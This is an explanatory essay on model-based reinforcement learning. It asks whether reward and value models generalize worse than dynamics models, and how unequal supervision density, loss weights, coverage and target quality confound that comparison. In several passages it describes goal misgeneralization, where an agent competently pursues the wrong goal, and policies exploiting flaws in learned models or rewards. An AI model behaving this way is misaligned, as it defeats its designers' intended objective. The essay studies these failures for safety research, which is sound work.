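# Supervision density and state coverage as confounds when comparing how dynamics, reward and value models generalize

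## The parts of a model-based agent and the claim that one part generalizes further

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. A model-based agent also learns to predict its surroundings, so it can simulate a course of action before taking it. Such agents usually contain three learned predictors: a dynamics model for what happens next, a reward model for how much reward a step brings, and a value function for how much reward is still to come.

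An agent's dynamics model, reward model and value function can fail by different amounts in situations unlike the training data. Some AI safety researchers expect the dynamics model to hold up better than the reward model and value function, which would leave an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. They may be right, but the components also learn from very unequal data. Every recorded step gives the dynamics model a specific target, while most steps carry no reward, and the value function trains partly on its own estimates. If an experiment finds that the reward model generalizes worse, the cause could be the nature of the reward function or the small amount of reward data.

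### The decision process and its three learned components

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), which presents an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action, or in many problems a probability for each possible next state. R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

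A transition is one recorded step, consisting of a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the behavior policy is the one that collected the training transitions. The agent tries to maximize its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state.

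The dynamics model learns from the next state. It assigns probabilities to possible next states, and training raises the probability of the one that actually followed:

dynamics loss = −log p̂(s′ | s, a)

The reward model learns from the recorded reward, and in the simplest version the loss is a squared error:

reward loss = (r̂(s, a) − r)²

Nobody records the value of a state, so the value function needs a substitute target. The standard one adds the observed reward to the network's own discounted estimate for the next state:

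value loss = (V̂(s) − [r + γV̄(s′)])²

Here V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V̂. The quantity in square brackets is a bootstrapped target, because part of it comes from the network it trains. In this simple form, the loss suits transitions whose actions the policy would have taken. Hansen and colleagues avoid this restriction by adding the action as a second input to the value function, so it can learn from steps chosen by another policy.

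Real systems train these parts in different ways. TD-MPC2 uses a single objective that sums the dynamics, reward and value losses. Its dynamics model predicts a compressed encoding of the next state, so a network produces that target too. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train their Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4, in stages. They first train the dynamics model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then add a reward model, and finally train a value function on trajectories that the dynamics model generates. The value targets therefore contain predicted rewards and predicted values, and no recorded reward enters them directly.

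Planning puts the components together. Starting from the current state, the agent proposes a sequence of H actions, runs the dynamics model forward to obtain predicted states s₁, s₂, …, and scores the sequence:

score = r̂(s₀, a₀) + γr̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴴV̂(s_H)

It then executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. TD-MPC2 works this way, sampling many sequences and shifting the sampling toward the ones that score well. Dreamer 4 plans ahead of time by training a policy on the simulated trajectories. In both, the dynamics model predicts outcomes and the reward model and value function rank them, so an error in any of the three affects the ranking.

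### One transition in a ten by ten grid

A toy example shows the inequality between the components. An agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid, with (1, 1) at the bottom left and (10, 10) at the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into a wall. One cell has a visible goal marker. Entering that cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. The state is the agent's cell and the marker's cell. The marker stays at (10, 10) throughout training.

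The behavior policy wanders about with some drift toward the marker. It records 50,000 transitions, of which 200 carry a reward. The discount factor is 0.95, and the value function estimates returns for a policy that always takes a shortest route to the marker. Two of the recorded transitions give the components these targets:

| Component | From (3, 7), move right | From (9, 10), move right |
|---|---|---|
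| Dynamics model | agent at (4, 7), marker at (10, 10) | agent at (10, 10), marker at (10, 10) |
| Reward model | 0 | 1 |
| Value function | 0 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 1 |

The 0.40 is the network's estimate of the value of (4, 7) partway through training. The correct value of (3, 7) is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, since a shortest route reaches the marker in ten moves. The target on that step is therefore about 0.25 too low, and will stay too low until the estimate for (4, 7) improves. The target for the move into the goal doesn't have this error, because the episode ends there and there is no later value to estimate.

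Now suppose someone moves the marker to (1, 10) after training. Two reward models fit the training data equally well. One predicts reward when the agent reaches the marked cell, and the other when it reaches the top right corner. They agree on all 50,000 training transitions but disagree once the marker has moved.

### The claim at issue

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines a class of failures in which a system's capabilities generalize to a new setting but its goal does not. The framework starts from two sets of network parameters that perform equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. The network's inductive biases and chance determine which one training finds.

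Their main example is an agent in a three-dimensional simulated world that has to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. During training, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It dodged obstacles skillfully but collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included the negative reward each time. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is also a failure to generalize, but of capability.

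A policy network such as this one has no separate reward model to inspect, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, turn Shah and colleagues' observation into a claim about components. They consider a policy that plans with a learned transition model (here called a dynamics model) and scores the plans with a learned reward model. If the transition model is poor in new situations, the agent acts incompetently, and a better transition model would likely help. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model could do harm, since the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. In an endnote, they extend the analysis to agents that evaluate plans with a value function.

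The grid shows how a better dynamics model can lower an agent's return. The marker is at (1, 10), the agent starts at (5, 5), and its reward model wrongly places the reward in the top right corner. With a bad dynamics model, the agent mispredicts where its moves will take it, so it wanders and occasionally crosses the marker by accident, earning 1. With a perfect dynamics model and the same reward model, it walks ten steps to (10, 10) in every episode and keeps pushing against the wall, for a return of zero.

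Ngo and colleagues present this as an argument about what could happen. It also makes the two kinds of failure look more distinct than they are. A planner searches for high scores, so it tends to find the places where its dynamics model errs in its favor. *RENEW* (2026) describes this problem, known as model exploitation, in which the policy finds transitions that the model misjudges and collects high simulated returns that do not transfer to the real environment. An agent pursuing a shortcut that exists only in its model can behave much like an agent with a wrong objective, so observing behavior is a poor way to decide which component failed.

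One reason to expect dynamics to carry over better is that the same dynamics serve many tasks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents this as the main attraction of learning them separately, since a new goal or reward function does not require learning the dynamics again. That is a sound reason to build agents this way, but it is little evidence about which component learns better. When the marker moves, the correct next cell for every move stays the same, but the correct reward for entering the old corner changes from 1 to 0. A test that moves the goal is therefore easier for the dynamics model by design.

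Some direct evidence comes from Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of it on video from all of Minecraft's dimensions, but supplied the players' actions only for the main one, the Overworld. They then tested how well the model predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, which look quite different. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them, it reached 76% on one measure of image similarity and 80% on another. So what it had learned about the effects of actions carried over to those dimensions. However, its training data included plenty of video from them, and in an earlier trial without any Nether video, the predictions there were poor.

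Other results point the opposite way. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests dynamics models on state-action combinations that are rare in expert demonstrations, although each state factor and each action is familiar on its own, and finds consistent failures across several environments and model families. The claim that dynamics generalize further is thus a claim about degree and needs a measure of generalization.

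### Gaps and confounds

The generalization gap of a component is the rise in its error from training conditions to new conditions:

gap = error under new conditions − error under training conditions

Error under training conditions should be measured on fresh transitions, because memorized ones would make it look too low. New conditions may mean unfamiliar states of the same process, such as a marker in a cell it never occupied during training, or a different process, such as a grid with extra walls. *Reinforcement Learning* treats generalizing across states and generalizing across environments as separate problems, and a component could do well at one and badly at the other.

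The component gap is one component's generalization gap minus another's, here usually the reward model's or value function's gap minus the dynamics model's. In a hypothetical example, the dynamics model mispredicts 1% of steps before the marker moves and 3% afterwards, a gap of 2 points. The reward model, tested on steps around the goal, goes from 2% wrong to 50% wrong, a gap of 48 points. The component gap is therefore 46 points. The subtraction is easy here because both errors are percentages of wrong predictions, but it is harder when one component predicts an image and the other a single number.

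The 46-point gap does not by itself show that reward models generalize badly by nature, because the reward model and the dynamics model were trained under different conditions. Such a difference is a confound if it could itself produce the gap. Similarly, a farmer who sows one variety of wheat in good soil and another in sand cannot tell from the harvest which variety is better.

Published comparisons already offer such explanations. *RoboScape-R* (2025) trains robot policies in simulation and compares several sources of reward in a scene that was absent from training. In that scene, a separately learned reward module gave meaningless rewards, while rewards derived from a large world model stayed sensible. The paper's explanation is that the module had no training on the new scene and the world model had massive data. That may well be correct, but the evidence for it is the reward curve of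 one successful trajectory. The two sources also differ both in what they predict and in how much data they had, so the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

Shah and colleagues report a cleaner case. In a grid game where apples give reward and monsters reduce it, they trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. The reward function never changed, and wider experience was enough to remove the failure. The same issue arises in the platform game CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there during training.

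In a typical model-based agent the components differ in at least four such ways:

- Their targets differ in density. Each transition in the grid gives the dynamics model one cell out of a hundred, and only 200 in 50,000 give the reward model anything other than zero. Dreamer 4 has the same imbalance on a larger scale, with whole video frames on one side and sparse yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks on the other.
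- Their losses can carry different weights. Where components share a network, the weights decide whose errors the shared parameters mostly serve to reduce. Hafner and colleagues divide each loss by a running estimate of its size to keep the terms comparable, and another choice would produce a different reward model from the same data.
- Their training data can cover different situations. When they fit Dreamer 4's reward model, Hafner and colleagues use a mixture in which half the sequences accomplish one of the tasks, but they apply the dynamics loss only to the half that they draw uniformly.
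- Their targets differ in noise and bias. The next cell in the grid is a recorded fact. The value target for the move from (3, 7) was 0.38 when the right answer was 0.63.

Differences in supervision density, weight, coverage or target quality could, alone or together, widen the generalization gap between components even if reward and value are not inherently harder to generalize. How much of an observed gap would remain if these factors were equal?

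## How much each training target tells the model

Rewards can be scarce because few of them are nonzero or because few transitions have reward labels. In the toy grid, all 50,000 transitions have a reward label, but only 200 of the labels are 1. The other 49,800 are still useful data, since each records a move that earns nothing. If we delete only the reward labels from 40,000 randomly chosen transitions, the dynamics model can still train on all 50,000, but the reward model has only 10,000, of which about 40 are positive.

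Rare reward events make a dataset imbalanced, which a researcher can treat by resampling the data or changing the loss. When labels are missing, the researcher has to collect them, guess them or do without. Many datasets have both problems. For example, a robot can log its movements automatically, but a person may have to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and most early attempts fail.

### Counting bits and counting unknowns

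One measure of supervision density is the entropy of a label. This is the average number of bits it takes to record the label if you know how often each value occurs and nothing else about the step. For a label that is 1 with probability p:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the grid, p is 200 in 50,000, or 0.4%, so a reward label carries about 0.04 bits. The dynamics model's target is the next cell, which amounts to the direction the agent moved. If the four directions are equally likely, that label carries 2 bits, about fifty times as much. The behavior policy's drift toward the marker makes little difference. If the policy moved up and right 30% of the time each, and down and left 20% each, the label would still carry 1.97 bits.

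However, the models also receive the state and action as input. Once a dynamics model has learned what "right" does, it can predict the result of the next move to the right, so that move's label adds nothing. The same is true of a reward model that has learned where the goal is. A label's entropy is therefore roughly an upper limit on what the label can teach, and most of those bits repeat what the model has already learned.

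Another count, the number of unknowns each model has to learn, favors the reward model. A tabular model stores a separate number for every case. With 100 cells and 4 moves, a tabular dynamics model stores the probability of ending up in each of the 100 cells for every pair of cell and move. Each set of 100 probabilities sums to 1, so only 99 are free, which makes 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 unknowns. A reward table needs one number for each pair, or 400.

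| | Dynamics model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per transition | 2 | 0.04 |
| Bits in 50,000 transitions | 100,000 | about 1,900 |
| Unknowns in a table | 39,600 | 400 |
| Bits per unknown | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Transitions per unknown | 1.3 | 125 |

For each unknown, the reward model has almost twice as many bits and about a hundred times as many transitions. So which component has less supervision depends on whether you divide the number of bits by transitions or by unknowns.

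A dynamics model can need fewer transitions if it learns a simple rule instead of a table. The table treats a move right from (3, 7) and a move right from (4, 7) as unrelated facts. A model that assumes each move shifts the agent by the same amount everywhere, except at a wall, has only four displacements to learn, and one transition per move, away from the walls, is enough to learn them. This works only if the environment follows one rule, the model's design favors that rule, and the data include the exceptions. If every cell behaved differently, for example because of a patch of ice or a one-way door, the model would need something like the full table again.

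The reward function also has a short description. A model that assumes exactly one cell gives reward needs only one positive example to find it, but that example does not show whether the reward depends on the marker or on the cell's position. The dynamics data are ambiguous in the same way. Because the marker never moved, the 50,000 transitions are consistent with a world where "right" acts as "left" whenever the marker is at (1, 10). The local rule excludes that possibility by assumption. The dynamics model's advantage when the marker moves therefore comes from a good assumption, and extra bits about the old arrangement would not replace it.

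### The cost of learning dynamics without a reward

Results on reward-free exploration make the count of unknowns more formal. In this setting, the agent first explores without seeing any reward, then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from the recorded data alone. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how many episodes of exploration this takes if the data must work for every possible reward function.

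For each state and each time step, the algorithm from Jin and colleagues sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by picking among these policies at random, estimates the transition table, and plans with whatever reward function it is given. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a tolerated shortfall of ε from the best return, the number of episodes needed grows as S²A/ε², times a power of H. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε², so no algorithm can avoid the S²A factor. If the agent knows the reward function from the start, the number of episodes needed is of order SAH²/ε², smaller by a factor of S.

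In the grid, S²A is 40,000 and SA is 400, nearly the sizes of the two tables. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain the difference intuitively. An agent that knows the reward can focus on the transitions that lead to it, while one that doesn't must learn them all. Steier's (2025) survey of such bounds, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats the extra factor of S as additional data collected up front, which can be reused for any later reward function.

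The original upper bound grew with the fifth power of the episode length H, which left open whether long episodes require much more data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) removed most of that dependence. For environments whose transition rules stay the same throughout the episode and whose total reward is at most 1, its algorithm needs about S²A/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. Longer episodes therefore add little to the number of episodes needed, which depends mainly on the number of states.

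Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier. To learn the dynamics, an agent has to visit every state and action that matters many times, and those visits are enough to learn the reward function too. Counting bits per transition gives the opposite impression. However, the remark assumes that each visit comes with a reward label and that the agent chooses where to go. A reward model trained on a fixed dataset may have neither advantage.

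The extra factor of S also depends on the tabular setting. Wagenmaker and colleagues studied linear Markov decision processes, in which a known list of d features describes each state and action, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in those features. States with similar features then behave similarly, so the agent can generalize to states it has never visited. In this setting, reward-free exploration takes on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, and even an agent that knows the reward needs at least d²H²/ε². Knowing the reward therefore no longer reduces the number of episodes, except possibly by powers of H, because in the worst case the agent must explore every direction in the feature space either way.

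*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) studies how few reward labels an agent needs if it chooses which ones to request. The agent first explores without rewards, then asks a person whether particular states and actions it recorded are good or bad. Each time, it asks about the case on which the reward functions still consistent with earlier answers disagree most. The answers can be noisy, as long as they are right clearly more often than not.

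The number of questions grows with H and with the square of a measure of the reward function's complexity, but does not depend on the complexity of the dynamics or the target accuracy ε. Kong and Yang point to an earlier practical system that learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 questions, against about a million environment steps. So a reward model trained on far fewer labels is not necessarily at a disadvantage, if the labels are well chosen and the model can represent the true reward function.

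In the grid, though, choosing labels well would not solve the original problem, because the agent can only ask about situations it has recorded, and the "marker" and "corner" reward models agree on all of them. If it recorded one episode with the marker elsewhere, the models would disagree, and a single reliable label there would show which is right. The usefulness of reward labels depends on which situations they cover as well as on how many there are.

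### Why a reward model can predict zero everywhere

When rewards are rare, a reward model can fail even on its training task. In the grid, a model that always predicts zero is right on 99.6% of steps and has a mean squared error of 0.004. That error is also very small next to the error of a dynamics model that predicts whole images, which matters if the two models share a network.

This failure occurs in practice. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, examined DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, the reward model missed most of the 24 sources of sparse reward, although the game is deterministic and the agent can observe its full state. In a simulated desk task, a robot arm had to complete three jobs in order. The reward model did not reliably detect completion of the second job, and the agent got stuck after learning the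 first.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can't time a reward exactly has a lower error if it predicts no reward at all. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 10. Predicting zero at every step gives a total squared error of 1. Predicting the reward at step 11 gives an error of 2, because the prediction is wrong at both steps.

The argument is right about a single mistimed spike, but squared error also favors spreading the prediction over the steps where the reward might arrive. If a model is equally unsure between steps 9, 10 and 11, its best prediction is one third at each, which gives a total error of two thirds, compared with one for predicting zero. Squared error alone should therefore produce small predictions around the event. In practice, these can be hard to tell apart from zero, since a reward equally likely at any of twenty steps would get a prediction of 0.05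 at each. Absolute error does favor exactly zero, because its best prediction is the median, which is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not.

DreamerV3 uses a "two-hot" loss instead of squared error, which turns reward prediction into classification over a fixed set of values. Lee and colleagues also tried squared and absolute error on the desk task, and reward prediction remained difficult with both. Absolute error made performance significantly worse, as expected from the argument about the median. The choice of loss matters, but it does not seem to be the root cause of the difficulty.

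DreamSmooth spreads each recorded reward over neighboring steps while keeping the total the same. For example, a reward of 1 at step 10 becomes one third at each of steps 9, 10 and 11. A model that is one step late then predicts one third at steps 10, 11 and 12, for a total squared error of 2/9. A model that predicts zero has an error of 3/9, so predicting the reward one step late is now better than predicting no reward.

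With smoothing, the reward model detected more of the rewards for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents ever reached. This comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because a prediction counted as a detection if it exceeded half the target reward at the right step, and smoothing lowers the target. With the Gaussian filter at the paper's Crafter setting, a reward of 1 becomes a peak of about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 would count. Still, agents trained with smoothing performed much better on the desk task, on turning a block in a robotic hand, and on moving rocks with a wheel loader, so the reward model had been limiting their performance.

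Better detection did not lead to better play in Crafter, where agents with Gaussian and uniform smoothing scored below plain DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected false alarms, because these filters move part of each reward to before the event, so the model must predict rewards that haven't happened yet. They compared filters that spread rewards only to later steps, in both directions, and only to earlier steps. Performance fell in that order, which supports their suspicion. A reward model can improve on the rare positive steps while getting worse on the common zero ones, so an experiment should report the error on each.

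Lee and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance alone explains the failure, by drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward. On the desk task, this resampling beat the baseline but learned more slowly than smoothing did. Enlarging the reward model made almost no difference. These are medians over three training runs, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that the shortage of positive examples is one cause among several. Resampling might help more in the grid, where the agent enters the goal cell at a definite step.

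A reward model that always predicts zero has a generalization gap of zero, because it is wrong on every step into the goal both before and after the marker moves. Low supervision density can therefore hide a gap as well as widen one. Before comparing components, a researcher should check that the reward model has learned the training task.

### When the reward label is missing

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed dataset without further interaction. If most transitions in the dataset have no reward label, the obvious approach is to train a reward model on the labeled ones and use it to label the rest. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared this with the cruder method of labeling every unlabeled transition with zero, or whatever the minimum reward is. The paper's algorithm learns a value function directly,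 without a dynamics model, so the unlabeled transitions provide information about which states follow which.

The grid shows why wrong labels can be harmless. If we delete the rewards from a random 40,000 transitions, as before, and replace them with zeros, a step into the goal is labeled 1 about one time in five, so the learned reward for it is about 0.2. Every value shrinks by the same factor, and the value of (3, 7) falls from 0.63 to about 0.13. The ranking of the moves stays the same, and so does the best policy. But if the deleted rewards were exactly those for entering the goal from (10, 9), the agent would learn that this entrance gives no reward and would detour to the other one.

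Yu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two errors. Wrong labels bias the reward, while extra transitions reduce the error that comes from having seen too little. In their bound, the bias grows linearly with the effective length of the task and the sampling error grows with its square, so zero labels should help most when tasks are long and labeled data are scarce. They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper, which earns a graded reward for its movement, and on a four-legged "ant" in a maze, which earns a reward only at the goal. Each task had 10,000 labeled expert transitions and a much larger unlabeled set. These are the scores, averaged over three runs:

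| Task and unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Learned reward labels | Zero labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behavior | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behavior | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |

In the mazes, labeling the unlabeled data with zero reward turned near failure into reasonable performance, probably because zero is the correct reward almost everywhere. On the hopper with mediocre data, zero labels lowered performance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to reward bias, but the true rewards did no better, so the extra data must have caused most of the drop. Reward bias is clearer in another of their hopper tests, which combined labeled data of medium quality with unlabeled random data. Zero labels lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, while true rewards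 raised it to 38.9. Using only the unlabeled transitions with high estimated value brought the zero-label score up to 33.2.

The learned reward labels did worse than zeros in all four rows. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reward models couldn't generalize from so few labels. Another reason they give is that policies learn to exploit states where the reward model predicts too much reward, and a label of zero is never too high. Learned labels did better on a simulated door-closing task, with 99% success against 12% for zero labels, but zero labels were ahead on average over the four door and drawer tasks, at 56% to 41%.

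These reward models learned from 10,000 transitions of expert behavior and then had to label up to a million transitions of much poorer behavior. Their poor results may mean that reward models generalize badly, but no dynamics model was tested this way, so it is unclear whether one would have done better with equally few and equally narrow data.

Theory offers a rough idea of how many labels an agent needs relative to transitions. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a cautious version of the learned-label approach, which subtracts a penalty wherever the reward model is uncertain. In the simplest case, their bound on the shortfall in return is a sum of two terms. With N₁ labeled and N₂ unlabeled trajectories of length H, and leaving out a factor common to both, the terms are:

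H / √N₁ + H^(5/2) / √N₂

The two terms are equal when N₂ is H³ times N₁. With ten-step episodes, the label term is larger only when the agent has more than a thousand unlabeled trajectories for each labeled one. This is a ratio of upper bounds that omit constants, so it is a guide at best. It is consistent with Jin and colleagues' view that transitions, rather than reward labels, are usually the main constraint.

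Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, has also been trained on data with only a small part labeled, but the missing labels were the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics model on all the video but supplied the actions for only some of it, using a learned placeholder for the rest. They scaled the results so that a model trained with no actions scores 0% and one trained with all the actions scores 100%. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on the other. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

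A dynamics model can learn from video without action labels because its target, the next frame, is still available. It can learn how the world looks and what tends to happen in it, then use a small number of labeled hours to learn which outcome goes with which action. A reward model has no target when the reward is missing. The dynamics model can therefore get most of its supervision from unlabeled video, and this advantage would grow if a developer added video from the web. A reward model can still benefit indirectly if its input is the representation learned from that video, as in Dreamer 4.

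Rewards in Dreamer 4 are rare. Hafner and colleagues derived them from events already recorded in the dataset, such as the player obtaining an item. The reward model trains on extra successful sequences, which they excluded from the dynamics loss "to avoid optimistic generations," since a dynamics model that had seen too many successes would predict success too often. Resampling that helps the reward model can therefore distort the dynamics model, which makes it hard to equalize supervision by training both on the same resampled data.

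### Denser rewards for robots

Another option is to make the reward more informative by scoring progress at every step instead of marking success at the end. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct but limited comparison. It improves robot policies by letting them practice inside a learned video model. The rewards can come from either a small image network, which gives a binary reward, or a model built on Qwen3-VL, a large pretrained vision-language model, which gives a dense one. The researchers found that the two performed comparably, and they preferred the small network because it was much faster.

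Based on the bit count, the dense reward should have had a large advantage. One possible reason it didn't is that the policies needed only to know whether an attempt had succeeded. Their training objective compares whole imagined attempts with one another, so correctly labeling each attempt as a success or failure may be nearly as useful as keeping a running score. The comparison of the two rewards also changes the network, the pretraining and the label at once, so it provides little evidence about the effect of density alone.

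The reward in such a system also depends on the dynamics model. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the video model imagined a successful grasp where the real robot failed. A reward model that classifies the imagined frames as a success is correct about those frames, but the reward is still wrong. More or better reward labels would not fix that error. Starting some imagined attempts near the critical moment helps, because the video model then has fewer steps in which to make errors.

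In Jiang and colleagues' main results, the policies' average success on a set of simulated manipulation benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 69.5% when the starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. They measured this on the same groups of tasks that supplied the video model's training data, and their real-robot tests also used the three tasks per robot on which they had trained. The results are therefore good evidence that a binary reward model can be adequate on familiar tasks, but little evidence about new ones. The RoboScape-R result does point to poor transfer, but only from one trajectory.

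## Loss weights and shared networks

In most agents that learn from images, the dynamics model, reward model and value function share an encoder, which compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that all three take as input. If the loss for predicting images trains the encoder to record the position of a robot's gripper, the reward model can use that position too, even though no rewards were needed to learn it. But no component can use a detail that the encoder has discarded. A component's supervision therefore includes whatever the other components' losses put into the latent state, which a count of its own labels leaves out.

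### One latent state, several losses

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, studied this sharing in DreamerV2, a forerunner of the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4. Its world model has four parts. The representation model computes the latent state from the current image, the last action and the previous latent state. The transition model, which plays the role of the dynamics model, predicts the same latent state without seeing the image. An observation model redraws the image from the latent state, and a reward model predicts the reward from it. All four train together on one weighted sum:

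total loss = w_o × observation loss + w_r × reward loss + w_d × dynamics loss

The observation loss is the squared error of the reconstructed image, and the reward loss is the squared error of the predicted reward. The dynamics loss measures how far the transition model's prediction is from the latent state computed with access to the image. It trains the transition model and pushes the encoder toward latent states that are easy to predict. The value function's loss is not part of the sum. The value function trains on trajectories that the world model generates, so it can use only the information that the other losses have put into the latent state.

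The three weights are usually about equal, but the losses don't have equal influence. The observation loss adds up the errors on all 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 pixel image with three colors, while the reward is one number. Ma and colleagues found that the observation loss was about a hundred times larger than the reward loss.

The difference in size between the losses matters when a shared latent state can't hold everything. Suppose the agent in the toy grid sees a picture instead of coordinates, and a pattern drifts across the floor. The latent state has room for either the pattern or the agent's exact cell. Recording the pattern would lower the observation loss by 20 per step. Recording the cell would lower it by only 1, since the agent covers few pixels, and would lower the reward loss by 0.004, the average error of a model that always predicts zero. With equal weights, the pattern reduces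 the total loss by 20 and the cell reduces it by 1.004. A reward weight of 100 raises the cell's reduction only to 1.4, and the weight would have to exceed 4,750 before training favored the cell. The figures of 20 and 1 are invented, but they show why a sparse reward has so little influence on a shared network.

Changing the reward weight would not make the latent state record the marker's position, because the marker was at (10, 10) in every training image. The observation model can always draw it there, and the reward model can predict reward from the agent's cell alone. When the marker moves to (1, 10), the encoder may fail to register the change, and then the reward model cannot locate the new goal. The error would appear in the reward prediction, although the encoder lost the information.

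### Turning up the reward weight

Ma and colleagues first tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pulling a lever up, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw into a wall. The agents learned much faster with a higher weight, but the best value varied by task, at 100 for the lever and 10 for the handle.

A different reward weight leads to a different policy, which then collects different data, so this experiment alone can't isolate the weight's effect on the model. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison offline. They recorded 250,000 steps from the whole training run of a separate DreamerV2 agent, including both poor and good attempts, and trained new agents on this fixed dataset with different reward weights. They then gave each world model the first 15 frames of an attempt at the lever task in which the robot failed to lift the lever,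 and used it to predict the next 35 frames with only the actions as further input.

The model with a reward weight of 1 learned a false link between the arm's movements and the lever's. It mispredicted both the rewards and what happened to the lever. The model with a weight of 100 did not make these errors. The observation loss did not prevent the false link, perhaps because the lever takes up little of the image.

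That is one attempt, chosen because the default agent failed at it, but a broader test supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the true positions of the relevant objects from the latent states, using 20,000 recorded segments from agents with default and raised reward weights. The network's error was lower for the models with the raised weight. So the stronger reward loss helped the latent states encode object positions, which is the kind of information a dynamics model needs.

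Removing the observation loss, the opposite extreme, also hurt DreamerV2, which learned more slowly and gave results that varied widely between runs. In a further offline test, Ma and colleagues kept the reward weight at 100 and compared models trained with and without the observation loss. Each model saw 35 frames and predicted the rewards for the next 15. The mean squared error was 0.379 with the observation loss and 0.416 without it. The 9% difference is modest, and they report no spread across repeated runs, but it suggests that predicting images helps a model predict rewards. A reward model in a shared network therefore gets more supervision than its reward labels alone provide.

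### Setting the weights automatically

The obvious way to balance the losses is to divide each one by its own size. The size fluctuates from batch to batch, however, so Ma and colleagues instead learn a slowly changing scale σ for each loss L and minimize

L/σ + log σ

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ = L, where L is now the average loss. Every scaled loss then equals 1. For a very small loss, this produces an enormous weight. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the reward weight grew so large that the dynamics loss diverged. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced log σ with log(1 + σ), which changes the weight to

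weight = 2 / (L + √(L² + 4L))

For three example losses, the two rules give:

| Average loss | Weight with log σ | Weight with log(1 + σ) | Weighted loss with log(1 + σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.004 | 250 | 15.3 | 0.06 |

The rule rescales an observation loss of 100 to 0.99 and a reward loss of 1 to 0.62. With a reward loss of 0.004, as in the toy grid, the observation loss is 25,000 times larger before the adjustment and still about 16 times larger afterwards. The rule greatly reduces the imbalance, but rare rewards remain at a disadvantage.

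The choice of rule also depends on what should be equal. Uncertainty weighting, an older method, estimates one scale for all the pixel values and counts each of them separately, so its term for the images is L/σ + 12,288 × log σ. Minimizing this holds the scaled observation loss at 12,288 and the scaled reward loss at 1, so each pixel value counts as much as the reward. The HarmonyDream rule counts the whole image as much as the reward, and it did better in a comparison on three tasks. Neither rule is uniquely fair, so an experimenter who wants to give two components equal supervision has to choose between them.

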